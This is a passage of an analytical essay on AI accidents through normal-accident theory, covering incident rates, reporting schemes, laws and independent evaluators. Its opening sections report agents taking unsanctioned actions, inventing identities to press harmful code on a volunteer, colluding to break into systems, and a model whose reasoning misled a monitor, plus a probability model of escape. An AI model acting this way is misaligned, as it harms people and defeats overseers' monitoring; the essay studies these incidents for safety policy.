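This is a problem for a simple system safety explanation. If the only fault had been a mistaken picture of the situation, as in the Mars Polar Lander accident, somewhat better information should have changed the model's behaviour. It did change Opus 4.7's behaviour, but Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the target was real.

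The model's reasoning also weakened a safeguard. Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor also concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Some of this conduct goes back to Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company had trained two, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other, which its employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on safety tests. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An investigator who treated the model as a faulty component would still need to ask how the company had chosen it.

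The clearest evidence about conduct comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, because the testers gave the models internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused. Some agents had instructions that wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution, but others with correct instructions behaved the same way.

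Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, shows how conduct and surroundings combine. Let *a* be the chance that an agent tries something outside its permitted scope on a given attempt, and *b* the chance that its surroundings let the action take effect. The chance of an escape on that attempt is then *ab*. Suppose the task is impossible, no monitor intervenes, and the agent gives up with probability *g* on each attempt. If these chances stay constant and the agent can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that it eventually escapes is

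*ab* / (*ab* + *g*).

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Change | *a* | *b* | *g* | Chance of eventual escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Better isolation | 2% | 25% | 1% | 33% |
| An agent readier to give up | 2% | 50% | 9% | 10% |

Perfect isolation would make *b* zero, so the agent could not escape however it behaved. Anthropic can therefore say both that its models were at fault and that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An agent also needs a working way to stop. In the fourth Anthropic incident, according to Bouke, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried seven more times.

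Impossible tasks seem to have mattered at OpenAI too. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. But some agents saw the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to join, so these figures do not show that impossibility alone caused the break-in.

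### What incident counts can show

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 Patriot engagements, a rate of 25 per cent, while Scharre's figures give 18 per cent. Estimates for Claude differ far more. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, among 141,006 evaluation runs, a rate of about 0.004 per cent. When it recreated the conditions of the worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, almost 20,000 times the first rate. The lower rate covers a great many ordinary tests of several models, whereas the higher rate is for one model in a situation designed to provoke it.

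The UK institute's figure is easier to interpret because its report gives the total number of runs. Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 4 and 15 per cent. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, where models have more safeguards and are seldom told to attack anything.

Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such a total, and they miss most of what happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages that an incident must pass: somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and judged relevant. Small differences at each stage multiply. If a dramatic accident has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage and a gradual harm has a 50 per cent chance, the database will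 include 53 per cent of the dramatic accidents but only 1.6 per cent of the gradual harms. If the two were equally common, the dramatic accidents would appear about 34 times as often in the database.

The companies with the most recorded incidents are not necessarily the most dangerous. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 39 incidents involving Tesla in one database and 12 involving the robotaxi company Cruise, but Tesla had far more cars on the road. The databases also rely heavily on the press, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that they overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

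Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Suppose that the use of AI triples and the number of reported incidents doubles. The incident rate seems to have fallen by a third. But if the share of incidents that get reported has halved, the real number has quadrupled and the rate has risen by a third.

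Databases are also a poor source of evidence on combinations of failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, counted only one main failure per incident. Under that method, the Uber crash might appear only as a failure to recognise a pedestrian. The details needed to tell the theories apart are mostly in companies' private records, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and laws requiring companies to report them are only beginning to appear.

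The databases can still show that a kind of accident has happened and help investigators find cases worth studying in depth. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) treats the databases as a starting point for estimating how often harm occurs. Better estimates would also need records of near misses.

Maas doubted that anyone would recognise a near miss in some AI applications. One plausible near miss is when a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to exceed its permitted scope. Bouke found that incident reports generally leave out such attempts, because people write the reports after an attempt succeeds. Researchers who test agents could record blocked attempts more easily, but only 11 of the 102 evaluations he examined fully distinguished them from successful ones.

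## Rules and institutions proposed for inevitable accidents

Even if some AI accidents are inevitable, governments and companies can still influence how often they happen, how much damage they do and who pays for it. Maas ended his 2018 paper with recommendations for regulators, which he called "largely speculative" because nobody had a clear answer to how to prevent normal accidents. He was hopeful partly because an AI system is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear power plant.

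### Maas's recommendations

The table pairs each of Maas's recommendations with the part of his diagnosis it seems meant to address. Maas himself does not match recommendations to causes one by one.

| Recommendation | Cause |
|---|---|
| Do not rely solely on a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves the system's decisions | People trust the system too much or cannot react in time |
| Reduce coupling or opacity | Errors spread quickly and are hard to notice |
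| Limit autonomy or speed outside the intended setting | Developers cannot test every situation in advance |
| Vary the designs in use | Similar systems can fail together or set each other off |
| Share incident reports and good practice | Safety competes with other goals, and companies keep quiet about failures |
| Apply the precautionary principle | Accidents are likely, but nobody can say how likely |

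Maas shares Dobbe's worry that the human in the loop will simply take the blame. He borrows the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. He adds that the human can also introduce new errors.

Several of these measures are meant to make accidents less likely, which is possible only if people can prevent at least some accidents. This is consistent with Maas's argument only if "inevitable" means that the accident rate cannot reach zero.

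Limiting autonomy outside the intended setting is easiest when the setting has a clear boundary. A robotaxi's maker can restrict it to mapped streets, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary, so a rule for it needs another trigger. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London, recommends "circuit breakers", like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices swing too far. A developer sets a risk threshold in advance and the system halts when it crosses that threshold, so this works only where halting is safe.

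Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious risk is not a reason to delay protection against it. A regulator can therefore act without a known accident rate, but the principle doesn't determine which measure to choose or how much to spend. The experts in London disagreed about the principle. Some wanted companies to plan for plausible incidents before releasing a system, because some harms cannot be undone. Others replied that such requirements are burdensome and speculative, and that opponents would call them overreach.

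### What varied designs cost

Varied designs are meant to stop one flaw from causing failures everywhere at once. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares a widely shared model to Microsoft Windows, which hackers attack because a single weakness gives them access to many computers.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals rely on one model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that disables it everywhere. If the hospitals instead split equally among ten models, each with the same but independent risk, the chance that at least one model fails in a year rises to nearly 10 per cent, but a failure usually affects only 100 hospitals. Either way, an average of ten hospitals a year are affected. Using ten models is worthwhile if losing 1,000 hospitals at once is more than ten times as bad as losing 100, which is plausible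 because patients would have nowhere else to go.

But the same safety budget may then have to cover testing for ten models. If that doubles each model's yearly risk, the average rises to 20 hospitals a year. Ten models that exchange data also form 45 pairs, and the two models in any pair might interpret the same data differently. A common data standard would replace those 45 links with ten links to the standard, but every hospital would then depend on it. The models also might not fail independently, since models from different companies share many of their errors.

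### Whether abandoning AI is an option

Perrow was willing to abandon a technology if its potential for catastrophe was too great and people could manage without it. Bianchi and colleagues say he offered a choice between abandoning a technology and redesigning it, then write that "abandoning AI is not an option". They leave out his middle category, technologies that should be restricted.

They give two brief reasons. The first is that hopes for a better future usually involve better AI. This shows that people expect benefits, but Perrow's test requires weighing those benefits against the possible harm, which the paper does not do. The second is that AI is too entangled with future economic development for anyone to stop it. But an industry that is hard to stop can still do more harm than good. Nuclear power was also part of the economy when Perrow proposed abandoning it.

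Their own point about availability supports a better argument. Anyone can copy a published model, so a country that gave up AI would not stop others from using it. The argument is weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build.

Governments can also apply Perrow's option of abandoning a technology to particular uses of AI, even if nobody could abandon AI as a whole. For example, Dietterich could not imagine making face recognition in police body cameras safe. A government can forbid that use and allow the same software elsewhere.

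### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is the proposal that writers most often connect with the theory. In 2021, Arnold and Toner urged the US government to consider a shared collection of reports on AI accidents and near misses, modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. To get companies to contribute, the government could protect commercial secrets, set common standards for reports or make some reports compulsory.

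Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine how nine American industries collect incident reports. They cite Maas, and Bianchi and colleagues, for the claim that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. They leave out tight coupling, which Perrow's theory also requires. But they hardly need the theory to justify monitoring systems in use, because they also point out that audits before release can miss problems and that models may show new abilities afterwards, and either reason would be enough.

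They set out seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Lesson from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding companies to account | One system rarely does both, because fear of fines discourages reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside groups, governments | Knowledge is scattered, so several channels collect more of it |
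| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Publishing a security flaw can help attackers, while safety lessons need to spread |
| Stage | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Near misses greatly outnumber serious harms |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory reports usually concern severe harm |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals often fear reprisals |
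| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or penalties | A report prevents nothing until somebody investigates and acts |

Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. Suppose a system averages one accident and 300 near misses a year, and the risk of both doubles. Two accidents in a year would be weak evidence of the change, since the chance of at least two was already about one in four at the old rate. Near misses would rise from about 25 a month to 50, which an analyst would notice within weeks. This assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes and that people keep reporting at the same rate.

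The most admired voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

American railways copied the scheme, again run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect AI would be more like rail than aviation. AI companies compete intensely, share little technical information, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Harm from a general-purpose model can also appear in any industry, so the people who see it may have no connection with the developer.

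Using several channels could help with this last problem. The longer version of their paper (2025) describes a study that estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent.

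### Adverse event reporting

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reach similar conclusions without relying on the claim that accidents are inevitable. They start from the premise that developers understand their own models far better than governments do, and that many risks appear only after release. They base their proposal on the adverse event reports that drug makers and doctors send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about harm from a medicine.

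They propose that developers be required to report a short list of severe events. Other events, and reports from anyone else, would go through a voluntary channel. Companies that report promptly would get some legal protection, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Agencies would review the list regularly and give researchers access to anonymised data. Where possible, reports would go through existing systems, so a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the FDA and one in an aircraft to ASRS.

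A short list prevents a flood of trivial reports, but it could also exclude new kinds of accident. The FDA partly avoids this by asking whether an event was unexpected as well as how serious it was. An AI scheme could similarly require a report of any serious harm that the developer's risk assessment had not covered.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, like today's incident databases, would need usage figures to estimate how large a risk is. People must also recognise an adverse event before they can report it. A patient may notice a rash after taking a pill, but someone whose loan application a model has wrongly rejected may never learn that a model was involved.

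The best evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, even when thieves also took the key. Closing this loophole reduced complaints about breaches by a further 13 per cent. Companies probably took more care once they had to admit their failures, so the study supports reporting as a deterrent more than as a way to learn.

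### Reporting laws in force

Wei and Heim found that four jurisdictions had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which had not yet taken effect when they wrote, covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. It lets a company send national regulators an incomplete first report and add details later. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

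California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state, and creates a channel for reports from the public. As enacted in 2025, it counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents, an omission that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake. The injury threshold will also exclude most of the near misses that would be useful for learning.

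The rules may soon become stricter. Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Kuang (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

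The Future Society notes that neither the EU's law nor California's settles whether a report should trigger automatic consequences or only add to the evidence. It also identifies a gap in enforcement, because government AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but no power to compel companies, while regulators with that power often lack the expertise to interpret a report.

### Independent investigators and evaluators

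Barkett and colleagues want an AI counterpart to the NTSB, which investigates independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings. Such an investigator can reconstruct how several failures combined, which is not possible from a collection of short reports. The second-by-second account of the Uber crash in Tempe depended on the access that an investigator like the NTSB has. Wei and Heim add that companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because it cannot regulate them, and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

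Barkett and colleagues also want outside evaluators to examine models before an accident. These evaluators should not need a developer's permission to access its models or rely on its funding, and they should be free to publish. Within companies, people who can halt a release should not answer to the managers who want to ship it. A release should move to its next stage only when there is positive evidence of safety, not merely a lack of bad news, which had reassured NASA.

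Two companies have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

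These arrangements come close to what Barkett and colleagues want on publication, but not on access, because the companies chose to grant it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for supervisors with legal powers, and a bank cannot decide to stop admitting them. Even so, an evaluator inside a company may see warnings that never reach senior managers, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. People who spend months inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. Rotating staff regularly would help, as would a second evaluator who works only from the records.

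### Learning from accidents that do not repeat

A report helps prevent a later accident only if something it describes happens again. A system accident is by definition a combination of failures that nobody foresaw, so reporting might seem to do little to prevent the accidents Maas had in mind.

Accidents may combine failures in new ways, but most of the individual failures have usually happened before, as at Three Mile Island. If an accident requires three independent failures to coincide, and reports of such failures help engineers halve the rate of each, the accident becomes an eighth as likely, even if nobody imagined the combination. Predicting the combinations would be much harder because there are so many.

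Accidents are also more likely to repeat in AI than in Perrow's industries because AI systems are copied. If thousands of companies run the same agent with the same tools, an unexpected combination of events at one company could soon occur at another, and a quick report could warn the rest. Lessons about a particular model may stop applying when its developer replaces it, but lessons about its surroundings, such as a badly isolated test environment, should last longer.

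Safeguards inside the system raise a different problem, because they add parts that can interact. Arnold and Toner imagine a robotaxi company that programs its cars to slow down when they detect a face near the windscreen. The feature works in tests. Then buses in several cities carry posters of Bruce Springsteen, and the cars brake sharply beside them, causing thousands of collisions. A reporting scheme does not control the cars, so it cannot cause an accident so directly, but it can become too complicated to work well. Wei and Heim point to American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

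Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would be enough, because organisations can drift towards disaster while following every rule. A company could file each report on time and treat the growing number of reports as proof that its safety process was working.

### Paying for accidents and preparing for them

The claim that some accidents are inevitable most clearly supports measures that take effect afterwards. Maas mentions liability and disaster insurance as problems that normal accidents raise, but does not propose a solution. In most legal systems, a victim has to prove that someone was careless. But after a system accident, the developer, the company that adapted the model and the company that used it may all have acted reasonably. The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for serious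 AI incidents where fault is too difficult to prove. A proposed EU directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but the European Commission withdrew it in early 2025.

If accidents are inevitable, it also makes sense to plan for emergencies. The Future Society observes that aviation and nuclear power require regular exercises, while many organisations that use AI have never tested their response plans. A drill can reveal that nobody knows who is authorised to shut a system down, and it is useful whatever combination of failures occurs.

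How much to spend still depends on the accident rate. Suppose that an accident would cost $10 million and that a measure costing $50,000 a year would halve the damage. If the chance of an accident is 2 per cent a year, the measure saves an average of $100,000 a year and is worth buying. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, an accident is still inevitable in the long run, but the measure saves an average of only $10,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

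Learning from an accident also requires that people survive it and can understand it. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for investigators to explain. Where such a failure is realistic, a reporting law would come too late, so the regulator would have to limit in advance what the system could damage, or forbid that use of the system, as Perrow would have done.
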